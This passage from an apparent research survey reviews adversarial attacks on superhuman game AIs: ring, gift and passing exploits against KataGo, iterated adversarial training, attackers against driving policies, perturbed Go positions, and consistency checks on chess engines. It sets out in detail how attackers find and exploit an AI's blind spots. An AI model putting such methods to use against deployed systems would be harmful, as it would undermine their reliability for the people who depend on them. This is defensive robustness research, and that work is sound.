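### The Go attackers against amateurs

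Tony Wang, a Go novice, played two games against each of his team's attackers. According to *Human games*, he beat the ring attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the attacker that exploits early passing by 253.5 and 314.5 points, on a board with 361 intersections.

The team then put the ring attacker on the Go server KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. Kyu ranks run from about 30 for a beginner down to 1, followed by dan ranks from 1 up to 9. JBXKata005, the KataGo version that Pelrine beat on the same server, ranked 9 dan, 25 ranks higher than the attacker.

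In these games, as in the matches against other Go programs, the attackers' search wrongly assumed that the opponent would reply like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better prediction would have helped much, because their attackers often fail even against other versions of KataGo. They didn't test this, so 17 kyu may understate the ring attacker's skill, though probably not by 25 grades.

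The results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the attacker. Each entry in this table is the row player's average score, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. KataGo plays with 4,096 visits. Its result against the novice is assumed, and the novice's result against the attacker comes from two games.

| | Against KataGo | Against the novice | Against the ring attacker |
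|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo** | 0 | 1 | −0.95 |
| **Novice** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Ring attacker** | 0.95 | −1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to almost zero, so a league of only these three players would end in a near tie. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) explains that the Elo rating, the standard measure of strength in chess, assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. No three ratings can reproduce a cycle. Fitted to this table, Elo would rate the players nearly equal and predict about a 50% chance of winning in every match, although each match is almost one-sided.

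### How bad play beats good play

The attacker plays only against versions of its target, so its reward doesn't penalize a move that would lose to everyone else, as long as the target responds badly.

An attacker could also win by outplaying KataGo through general skill, but that would probably take about as much training as KataGo itself received. The attacker that exploits early passing needed only a tiny fraction of that. Once an attacker has found a way to induce a blunder, it wins nearly every game, so further skill would earn it almost no extra reward.

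Such blunders exist because self-play almost never reaches some positions. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 essay on the ring exploit, KataGo's developer David Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for other reasons. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. After the developers started a small share of KataGo's training games from ring positions, its evaluations of many of these positions changed dramatically within two months, which suggests that lack of practice was a large part of the problem.

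Bad moves can be part of the attack. Before the ring attacker started using rings, it gave up most of the board to lure KataGo into building one huge, vulnerable group. As this method improved against the strongest network, its win rate against a much earlier KataGo checkpoint fell.

In a sample of the games, Wang and colleagues found that the early checkpoint made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. They found no sign that it had detected the danger. They compare its play to that of human beginners, who often defend at random because they can't tell when a defence is necessary. The strongest network plays where it predicts a larger gain in points, so it leaves the group undefended. This may be one reason a novice can survive against an opponent that beats KataGo, although a simpler reason is that the novice doesn't misjudge rings.

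### Do cycles disappear near the top?

Before the attacks on KataGo, there was reason to expect that weak opponents could not beat such a strong program. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of that skill level beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another. It narrows towards the strongest strategies. It also narrows towards the weakest, because few strategies lose to everything.

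"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles among strategies of middling skill can be enormous, and that Go has a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. In the proof, each strategy begins by placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Both players then look up their numbers in a table that lists the winner of each pairing, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a giant cycle. These strategies are legal, but nobody who wanted to win would use them.

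The evidence for the narrow tip is experimental. For most of the games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players by varying how much search simple programs did, including some programs that tried to lose. They tested Go only on very small boards, such as 3 by 3. None of these players had trained to beat a particular opponent, so the sample was unlikely to contain anything like the attackers of KataGo.

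Records of human games are broadly consistent with the hypothesis. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) analyzed over a billion online chess games and found that cycles were most common at middling ratings, around 1300 to 1700, and rarer at high ones. Bertrand and colleagues found that results among elite online chess players fit a ranking without cycles when the analysis included only pairs who had met more than 80 times. Results among StarCraft players fit such a ranking less well, even with more than 200 games per pair. But the chess data included only games between players rated at least 2200, which would exclude a beginner with one very effective trick.

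In the simplest form of the hypothesis, strategies belong to layers, and each one beats every strategy in every lower layer. KataGo, the novice and the ring attacker must then share a layer, because KataGo beats the novice, the novice beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Anyone who beats the novice but loses to KataGo must also be in that layer, since they can't be in a lower layer than the novice or a higher one than KataGo. This puts nearly all human players, from weak amateurs to top professionals, in one layer, which makes the layers useless as a measure of skill.

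Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games lack such neat layers, and they use a looser grouping in practice. They find an equilibrium for the whole set of players, put every player it includes in the first group, remove them, and repeat with the rest. For the three players in the table, the equilibrium gives each a probability of about one third, so all three land in the first group. Pelrine can beat KataGo with the ring trick and would presumably beat the other two. If he is added, he forms the first group alone and the other three drop to the second. The grouping depends heavily on which players are in the sample.

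The Go result shows that a program can beat every human in normal play without being near the narrow tip, where hardly any strategy can beat a player. It is still consistent with the claim that cycles become rarer among players who are all strong, because two members of this cycle are weak. A perfect player, at the very top, would still lose to nobody. Czarnecki and colleagues warned that a training algorithm asked to beat a chosen set of opponents may find very weak strategies that do so.

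### Weak play as evidence of a specific flaw

An attacker that beats KataGo might simply be better at Go. Wang and colleagues write that if a more efficient training method produced a stronger player, they would hesitate to call it an attack. They therefore look for a cycle in which the attacker beats the target, the target beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the attacker. If the attacker won through general skill, it would beat the ordinary player too. Its losses to amateurs suggest that its success depends on something particular to KataGo.

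By the same reasoning, it is evidence of a flaw in TiZero when one of MADRID's weaker reference policies reliably outperforms it from some position. However, a cycle doesn't identify the flaw. Both Go attackers lose to amateurs, but one exploits early passing and the other exploits rings, a difference found only by looking at the games. The blinding test in the robot study gives more detail than a cycle does because it traces the failure to one part of the target's input.

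### Strong players can exploit too

An opponent does not have to play badly to exploit an agent. Pelrine, an expert, learned the ring trick and used it alongside ordinary good moves.

A chess experiment shows how much knowledge of an opponent can add to sensible play. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) paired two networks of similar strength, one trained on human games and the other by self-play. Playing alone against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish, they scored 0.40 and 0.35 points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. When the networks were paired, a "manager" chose between their moves whenever they disagreed. A much stronger version of Stockfish as manager raised the score to 0.50. A manager that could simulate how the opponent and the two networks would continue raised it to 0.80, although every move still came from a competent network. Some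 of that gain came from knowing the networks' future moves rather than the opponent's, so it doesn't measure exploitation alone.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* introduced a method for exploiting an opponent's suspected tendency while limiting the loss if the suspicion is wrong. In two-player Texas hold'em, the resulting strategies exploited the tendency and were substantially more robust than best responses.

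Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off. Against a player who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper gains an average of 0.25 points per game, but it loses 1 point per game to a player who always plays scissors. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third gains about 0.17 points per game against the first player and loses at most 0.33 points per game on average, whoever the opponent is.

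Standard attack training has no such limit on losses to other opponents, so nothing discourages the attacker from playing badly against them. Adding a limit could produce an attacker that beats both KataGo and the novice. KataGo would still have the flaw, but a cycle of wins and losses would no longer reveal it.

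## Whether repeated attacks find different weaknesses

Wang and colleagues found the ring trap only after they had blocked KataGo's early passing. Tseng and colleagues then attacked networks with three different defences against the ring trap and beat all of them. Almost every new attacker still trapped rings, so the number of weaknesses they found depends on whether different ways of trapping a ring count as different weaknesses.

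### Training on hand-made ring positions

KataGo's developers built one of the defences, and in December 2022 they began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attacker's games. Online players kept finding other ring positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as the developers added them. By May 2023 the network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original ring attacker, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The December 2023 network never lost to it.

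The protection did not extend far beyond that attacker. Wang and colleagues had trained it further against the May 2023 network, bringing its win rate to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the improved version for several more months, regularly switching to the newest KataGo network. The result, the "continuous attacker," won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's extra training left fewer ring positions that still worked.

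Another attacker started from a much earlier checkpoint of the original one, saved when it could beat KataGo without search but had not yet learned to use rings. It found a new weakness and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

This "gift attack" relies on a rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two. KataGo would normally take one stone back at once, but the rule forbids it here because it would recreate an earlier position. The attacker uses the extra move to complete a second eye, which brings a dead group back to life. In a game on *Positional adversarial training*, a page of the project's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24, but lost through two such gifts, at moves 344 and 366.

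David Wu's best guess, in a comment under *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, is that the network overgeneralised from harmless cases. The same shape is fairly common in normal games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift does no harm. When he changed the repetition rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than mistakes about rings.

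In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker won none of 200 games, down from a 91% win rate, and the continuous attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues took the attacker that had reached 47% and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, this time against the May 2024 network. It learned to build larger rings and won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits.

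### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers devoted well under 1% of their training games to ring positions, so more training on them might have worked better. Tseng and colleagues therefore took the KataGo network from the original ring attack and trained it in rounds.

1. Train the network until its results against the latest attacker stop improving. It plays 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself.
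2. Freeze the network and train the attacker against it, until the attacker wins most games or the computing budget runs out.

In each round, the network soon beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. After nine rounds it still played well above human level, although it lost 66% of its games to the undefended original when both used 4,096 visits. The ninth attacker had trained against the network at no more than 512 visits, but it won 42% of its games against the network at 65,536 visits.

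Tseng and colleagues also attacked the final network with two attackers that had not taken part in the rounds. One started from the same early checkpoint as the gift attacker. It leaves many of its own stones in *atari*, where KataGo could capture them on its next move, and gets KataGo to form a ring held together by "bamboo joints", pairs of stones that face each other across a gap and are normally very hard to cut. In a game on *Iterated adversarial training*, the first joint appears on move 24 and a large ring by move 102. The attacker then threatens to cut a joint, KataGo connects it instead of capturing one of the stones in atari, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

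The atari attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The win rate of the other new attacker, which begins by passing several times, fell from 91% to 5%. The nine rounds therefore seem to have protected the network well at high visit counts, at least against attackers that had not trained alongside it.

When the target used 512 visits, the attackers searched slightly more, with 600. This extra search was not the main reason they won, since the gift, atari and passing attackers still won between 55% and 91% of their games when Tseng and colleagues cut their search to 64 visits.

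### A different kind of network

Wu suspected that KataGo misjudged rings because its network was convolutional, meaning that each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into small patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others in every layer.

The researchers trained a vision transformer Go program from scratch on its own self-play games for 563 GPU-days. They estimated that it played about as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536. The original ring attacker, without further training, beat it in 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat it with a ring at that setting, in a game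 shown on *Vision transformer*.

A small convolutional network with similar training was highly vulnerable to the same attacker, so the attack doesn't depend on anything specific to transformers. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, but they don't rule out that a transformer much deeper than their 16-layer one would avoid it. Their transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where a network has less distance to cover, so lack of depth is a less likely explanation.

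The result is relevant to KataGo's current networks, but Tseng and colleagues tested none newer than May 2024, when the project began releasing a larger design that their software did not support. In April 2026 KataGo started generating self-play games with an even larger network, and by September 2026 it had moved on to training transformers. Nobody appears to have published an attack on any of these newer networks, so how well they would resist one is unknown. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers will be enough to stop attacks, but the newer networks may still do better if they have trained on many more ring positions.

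### One ring trap or many

The table lists the main attackers. Each attacker's compute includes the training of whatever network it started from.

| Target | Attacker | Win rate (target's visits) | Attacker's compute, as share of target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
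| KataGo, May 2024 | Big ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Passing | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original, trained further | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last percentage is so high mainly because the transformer trained only briefly. Tseng and colleagues describe sixteen attackers that came after the original ring attacker, including those from the first eight rounds, and fifteen of them trap rings.

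A human can usually defend against all fifteen of those attacks in the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time, and that someone who knows how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

The networks did not generalise in this way. Wu points out that ring fights differ in the size of the ring, whether it has an eye, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and many other features, which combine into a huge number of situations. Self-play explores the equivalent fights without rings well enough, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over to ring fights. The attackers used different situations across the nine rounds. The first used a small living group inside the ring and the second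 a very large one. The fourth to sixth placed the inside group at the edge of their own territory, and the ninth used a small diamond.

Two exploits can be counted as the same weakness if fixing one also removes the other. By this test, the ring attackers exploited several weaknesses. Training KataGo on the continuous attacker's positions nearly eliminated that attacker's wins, but the big-ring attacker still beat the retrained network. The big-ring attacker also beat KataGo networks from before this training, so the training had not created the weakness it exploited.

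But the count then depends on the method of repair. If a future training method taught KataGo to judge rings in general, that one repair would stop all fifteen attacks, and they would count as a single weakness under the same test. The gift attack would probably still count separately, because it involves a different rule and a different shape.

The attacks also differed in difficulty when Pelrine tried to copy them by hand. He needed more than 20 tries to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the continuous attacker's ring. With the big ring, he succeeded on his third try, at 4,096 visits. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo played without search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift.

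### What made the attacks differ

The variety in the attackers' methods came from changes in where each attacker started and what it trained against. Their reward did not favour new methods over old ones.

The gift attack suggests that starting from an early checkpoint helps an attacker find a different weakness, because an attacker that already uses rings gains little by abandoning them. But the atari attacker started from the same checkpoint and still ended up using rings. The two attackers had different targets, so the target probably matters too. The attacker trained against the transformer developed its own style, with crowded boards and small groups inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues ran each combination of starting point and target only once and sometimes changed other settings midway, so we can't tell from their results whether the starting point, the target or chance led to these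 differences.

Training could also get stuck on a poor attack. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their targets, but the ninth-round attacker beat all three targets. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers may have kept refining the first method that somewhat worked. When the researchers started training an attacker from KataGo's own network, which already played superhuman Go, its win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

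The starting point may also affect how well an attack holds up against search. The gift and atari attackers started from early versions and failed at high visit counts, while the continuous, big-ring and ninth-round attackers started from versions that could already beat a strong KataGo. The passing attacker doesn't fit this pattern, because it also started from a late version but won only 5% of its games at 4,096 visits.

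### Why variety is expensive

Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 5,114 GPU-days on attacks and 282 on defences, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The ratio is still about 15 to 1 without the ninth attack, which no defence trained against. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack took 1,195, though the team thinks a better curriculum would have cut the attack by 420 GPU-days.

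An attack nevertheless takes much less compute than training the target. The ninth round of attack took 1,005 GPU-days, or under 4% of the target's total. The table lists 26% for the ninth-round attacker because that figure includes every attacker before it. Someone who wants to win games can therefore do so easily, but a developer would need a lot of compute to practise against hundreds of attacks.

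Because it is so easy to defend against a known attack, Tseng and colleagues suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. They call for attack methods that produce more varied opponents with less compute, and also mention training against a population of strategies. Nobody knows how large the collection would have to be. If Wu is right about the number of ring fights, no collection could cover them all, and the defence would work only if the network began to generalise after enough examples.

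### Asking for different crashes

Another way to get variety is to reward each attacker for a different kind of failure. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tried this in a driving simulator. A fixed policy drives the tested car, and the attackers control two or three other cars. The attackers earn reward for causing crashes in which the tested car is at fault.

An earlier method, VDARS, trains attackers with one hand-written reward. AED uses the language model GPT-4o to write a separate reward for each of three crash types (left lane change, right lane change, and rear-end). GPT-4o writes six candidate rewards for each type, and the researchers train attackers on each candidate. A person then watches videos of the crashes and picks the best candidate. Finally, a learned reward model steers training away from crashes that are the wrong type or not the tested car's fault.

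Qiu and colleagues gave each method three training runs per test. The most common crash type in the first run counted as 1. Each later run added the share of its valid crashes that belonged to the most common type not yet counted, so the highest possible score was 3. They report that AED scored at or near 3 across two road layouts and three driving policies, while VDARS typically found one or two types.

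This comparison favours AED because each of its runs targeted a different one of the three types that earned points, whereas VDARS used the same reward in all three runs. The scoring can also hide variety within a run. On the highway, against one of the policies, two VDARS attackers caused left-lane crashes in 34% of simulations, right-lane crashes in 40% and rear-end crashes in 2%. If every run had these rates, VDARS would score 1 + 0.45 + 0.03 = 1.48, even though each run contained all three types. Comparing AED with three hand-written rewards, one per type, would show how much of its advantage came from the language model and how much from targeting three different types of crash.

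AED's attackers did cause the requested crashes far more often in that highway test, at rates of 100%, 95% and 61%. On the roundabout, their rates were much lower, and VDARS sometimes did better. Against one policy, VDARS caused rear-end crashes in 14% of simulations, compared with 3% for AED.

A list of failure types can only lead to failures that a person or language model thought to include, and KataGo's gift probably would not have been on it. Different entries may also share a cause. For example, a car that misjudges the speed of traffic in the next lane could crash while moving left and while moving right. Qiu and colleagues did not retrain the driving policies to test whether fixing one type of crash would prevent the other.

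## Ordinary-looking Go and chess positions that superhuman engines misjudge

The attackers that beat KataGo had to play whole games to reach a position that it misjudges. Researchers can also look for such positions directly, without training an opponent. In Go, they have made tiny changes to positions from real games and used a strong program to check that the changes should not matter. In chess, they have tested engines without a stronger judge, by comparing the engines' evaluations of positions that must have the same value.

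### Adding stones that make no difference

An image classifier can mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for a similar weakness in Go programs. Every change to a Go board is visible, so they needed another definition of a harmless change. They added one stone, or one of each colour, that should not affect who is winning, kept the same player to move, and checked whether the program blundered.

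The search uses a strong program called the *examiner*, KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits, to determine which added stones are harmless. V(s) is the examiner's estimate of the chance that the player to move wins from position s. A stone is *meaningless* if adding it changes V(s) by at most 0.1. For example, a stone that lowers V(s) from 0.80 to 0.74 is meaningless, but a drop to 0.65 is too large. When the search adds two stones, each must be meaningless alone, and together they must change V(s) by at most 0.1. The stones must also lie in territory that one player already controls, where an extra stone usually just wastes a turn.

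The target has to be right before the change and wrong after it. Lan and colleagues ran two versions of the attack:

- A *value attack* succeeds if the target's estimate of its winning chances is within 0.15 of the examiner's on the original board and at least 0.5 away on the changed one.
- A *policy attack* succeeds if the target's move costs it at most 0.15 in winning chances on the original board and at least 0.5 on the changed one.

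In a policy attack, the target's original move must also remain good on the changed board, and its new move must already have been bad on the original board. The target's own original move therefore shows that a good move was available on the changed board, much as a reference policy does in MADRID.

The examiner could fall for the same trick, especially when the target is KataGo too. Lan and colleagues therefore give it a hint, which is the best move from the original board. If s′ is the changed position and s″ is the position after that move, they use

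max(V(s′), 1 − V(s″)).

The second term subtracts the examiner's estimate from 1 because it is the opponent's turn after the hinted move. Suppose the added stones cause the examiner to wrongly estimate the player's chance of winning at 0.35. After the hinted move, the examiner estimates the opponent's chance at 0.12, so the search uses 0.88 for the player.

The examiner can be wrong even with a hint, so Lan and colleagues wanted mistakes that a much weaker player, the *verifier*, could confirm. In Go, the verifiers were amateur players who checked a sample of the results after the search finished.

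### Two shortcuts

An average game has about 600,000 changed positions, far too many to check with 800 visits each. Lan and colleagues reduce the work by searching backwards from the end of the game. A stone that would gain something late in the game would usually have gained something earlier too, when less of the board was settled. So once the examiner finds a stone meaningful, the search can rule it out in earlier positions without another full check.

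The other saving comes from an inequality. Write v for the target's estimate. A value attack needs v(s′) to be at least 0.5 away from V(s′), and V(s′) to be at most 0.1 away from V(s). It follows that

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

V(s) is already available from the search, and when the target plays without search, v(s′) takes a single network evaluation. Any position that fails this test can be thrown out before it reaches the examiner. Three made-up positions, each with V(s) = 0.90, illustrate the test.

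| Target's estimate, v(s′) | Distance from 0.90 | Examiner's estimate, V(s′) | Target's error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.28 | Not needed | At most 0.38 | Discarded at once |
| 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.40 | Checked, but not a success |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.53 | Success |

For the first position, a harmless change would leave the examiner's estimate between 0.80 and 1.00, so the target could be wrong by at most 0.38. The filter never discards a success, and it removed more than 99% of the candidates.

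A similar filter works for policy attacks. Attacks on KataGo's network without search needed an average of 128,228 evaluations by the target per game, but only 666 by the examiner. At 800 visits per examiner call, the total is about 661,000 network evaluations. It would have been 103 million if the examiner had checked all 128,228, so the filter made the search about 155 times faster.

### How often the programs blundered

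Lan and colleagues attacked four programs on 99 games, some between top professionals and others involving versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. When the programs played without search, adding two stones was enough to make KataGo choose a losing move in 92% of games. The figure was 96% or 97% for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI.

KataGo was by far the strongest of the four programs, and one added stone tricked it into a bad move in only 70% of games, compared with 87% to 93% for the others. But its win estimates were easier to distort than those of Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, so playing strength was a poor guide to how reliable a program's evaluations were.

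To see how much search helps, Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself.

| KataGo's visits | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones | Wrong win estimate, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

Searching with only a few visits did not protect against losing moves. If the network gives the right move a very low probability, a short search barely explores it. In one example at 50 visits, KataGo could have killed a large white group, but after two stones were added, it saved four of its own stones instead. More visits give the search more chances to correct the network. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, also found that search hides some failures in AlphaZero-style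 networks.

The 68% is 13 of 19 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 85%. The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves, but in the detailed results that is the figure for win estimates. The rate counts games rather than positions, so one blunder anywhere in a game is a success. At 50 visits, the search tried about 90,000 changed positions per game, and KataGo evidently plays well in nearly all of them. The systematic tests stop at 50 visits, so they don't show how many of these blunders KataGo would still make with thousands of visits, where the ring attack still works.

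The success of the one-stone policy attack also depends on the choice of games. It failed in all 20 games that Lan and colleagues generated by having KataGo play a much weaker version of itself. They suggest that when one side is far ahead, it is hard to find a single move bad enough to lose.

### What the human verifiers could confirm

Three amateur Go players, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, looked at 100 randomly chosen examples from all the experiments. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and they agreed on the rest after more thought and discussion.

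They also saw the target's moves before and after the change. They recognised every new move as a losing mistake when the target had played without search, but only 70% when it had used search. Lan and colleagues explain that search avoids the crudest errors and leaves subtler ones. But the examiner might be wrong about some of the other 30%, because looking for disagreements between two programs also turns up the examiner's own mistakes. If the 70% applied to the 13 games that KataGo lost at 50 visits, people would recognise the mistake in about nine of them.

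Seeing the original move made the task much easier, because the amateurs only had to recognise which of two moves was better rather than find the better move themselves.

In a test on NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures, Lan and colleagues replaced the human verifiers with a program. The program had lost all 1,000 of its games against the target network, but it could confirm blunders by the target in half of the 20 games they searched.

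### Too much attention to the last move

KataGo's network receives the most recent moves as well as the current board. Lan and colleagues noticed that many of the successful policy attacks worked because the network relied too heavily on the last move. In the example with the large white group, the network found the right move when its input showed a nearby white stone as the last one played.

A simple defence averages the network's move probabilities over two versions of the game record that lead to the same board but end with different moves. Without search, this cut the success of one-stone policy attacks from 84% to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%. It protected KataGo better than 25 visits of search did, and required one more network evaluation per position. The order of moves therefore explains some of the blunders, but most games still contained at least one.

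### Testing a chess engine without a better judge

Lan and colleagues' method depends on an examiner that is usually right, and there may be no such examiner for the strongest available program. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, avoid this problem by looking for contradictions. If an engine gives different values to two chess positions that must have the same value, it has misjudged at least one of them.

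The size of the contradiction also puts a lower bound on the error. Suppose an engine rates two equivalent positions at 0.6 and 0.1, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Both positions have the same true value, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.5, and at least one of them must be 0.25 or more.

Fluri and colleagues applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built like AlphaZero, at 400 visits per position. The last three columns show how often the engine's two evaluations differed by more than the stated amount.

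| Check | What should not change the value | Positions tested | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 random | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | Playing the move that Leela rates best | 400,000 from master games | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | Playing the only legal move | 400,000 from master games | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
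| Position mirroring | Swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 from master games | 0.07% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The check on recommended moves is slightly less strict than the others. Fluri and colleagues don't count small shifts in evaluation as failures, because an evaluation can legitimately change as the game gets closer to its end.

Large contradictions are rare, but they occurred in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position, from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After that move, the estimate dropped to zero because White could force checkmate.

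A contradiction doesn't show which evaluation is wrong, and the checks miss any error that affects both positions equally. For example, if a Go program misjudges a ring of stones, it may well misjudge the mirror image in the same way and pass the check. An engine can also misjudge a position and still play the best move.

More search reduced failures slowly. Raising visits from 400 to 3,200 cut failures on the recommended-move check by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure. At that rate, halving the failures takes roughly two to four times as much search.

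Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of the engine Stockfish, each with enough search to match Leela's strength. The version with a hand-written evaluation function needed to search 4.1 million positions per move, while the version with a neural network needed only 81,000. The hand-written version gave inconsistent evaluations less often, but this advantage disappeared when it too searched only 81,000 positions. The amount of search therefore seems to have mattered more than the quality of the evaluation function. Stockfish's inconsistency rates can't be compared directly with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win or loss much more readily.

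*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) extends the same approach to language models that evaluate chess positions, using symmetry checks such as rotating the board or swapping the colours. Rotating the board changes the model's input text but not the value of the position.

### Breeding worse contradictions

Random sampling mostly turns up small contradictions. To find larger ones, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm on boards without pawns:

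1. Generate 1,000 random positions.
2. Score each by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board is rotated by 180 degrees.
3. Select high-scoring positions and pair them up.
4. Swap some matching pieces between the two boards in each pair.
5. Change each board slightly at random, for instance by moving a piece or changing whose turn it is.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to 20 generations, then the search restarts with new random positions. Each run evaluated 50,000 positions in total, as did the random search it was compared with. Leela used 1,600 visits.

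| Difference in evaluation | Random search | Genetic search, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Over 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Over 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Over 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |

The genetic search found fewer small contradictions but more large ones. Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times as many failures, which matches the first run's results for differences over 0.75. That multiple is imprecise because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five, and using the second run's figure would raise the multiple to 20.

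It is also unclear how many different failures these are. In a genetic algorithm, new positions inherit arrangements from successful ones, so a population can fill up with near-copies. Unless the runs stopped early, 50,000 positions amount to only two or three populations. Lan and colleagues' search stops at the first success in each game, so any variety must come from differences between games.

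Neither method keeps an archive like MADRID's, but adding one would be simple in principle. The chess search could sort positions by which pieces are on the board, and the Go search could sort them by how far the added stones are from the fight the program misplays. The archives would show whether the failures are spread widely or concentrated in a few kinds of position.

### Does it matter if a position would never occur?

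Wang and colleagues object that the positions Lan and colleagues changed are unrealistic, because the added moves leave a game record in which the target has just passed or played a pointless stone, which a strong program would be unlikely to do. They also argue that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular stone would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

Lan and colleagues argue that a Go program that generalises well should find a decent move in any legal position, as people do. They acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found.

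Wang and colleagues ask whether an opponent can beat the program in a real game, so a position matters to them only if the opponent can bring it about. Lan and colleagues ask whether the program has learned to judge Go positions in general or only the kind it meets in self-play. An unreachable position is fair evidence on that question, just as MADRID's random football placements are. The question also matters to people who use Go programs to analyse positions of their own choosing.

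However, the odd game record is a problem on either view. The experiment with reordered moves suggests that some of the blunders may be responses to the record rather than to the stones. Showing the network the same stones as if the players had placed them much earlier would help distinguish these two causes.

This objection applies to the board transformations and the genetic search, which use random boards without pawns, but not to the three of the four chess checks that start from positions in master games.

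*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much realism matters when testing Stockfish. It repeated an experiment by Méndez and colleagues, who had reported many contradictory evaluations of mirrored positions. The original experiment included randomly generated positions and had Stockfish search only ten half-moves ahead, a depth that four titled players told Martin and colleagues was too shallow for any serious use.

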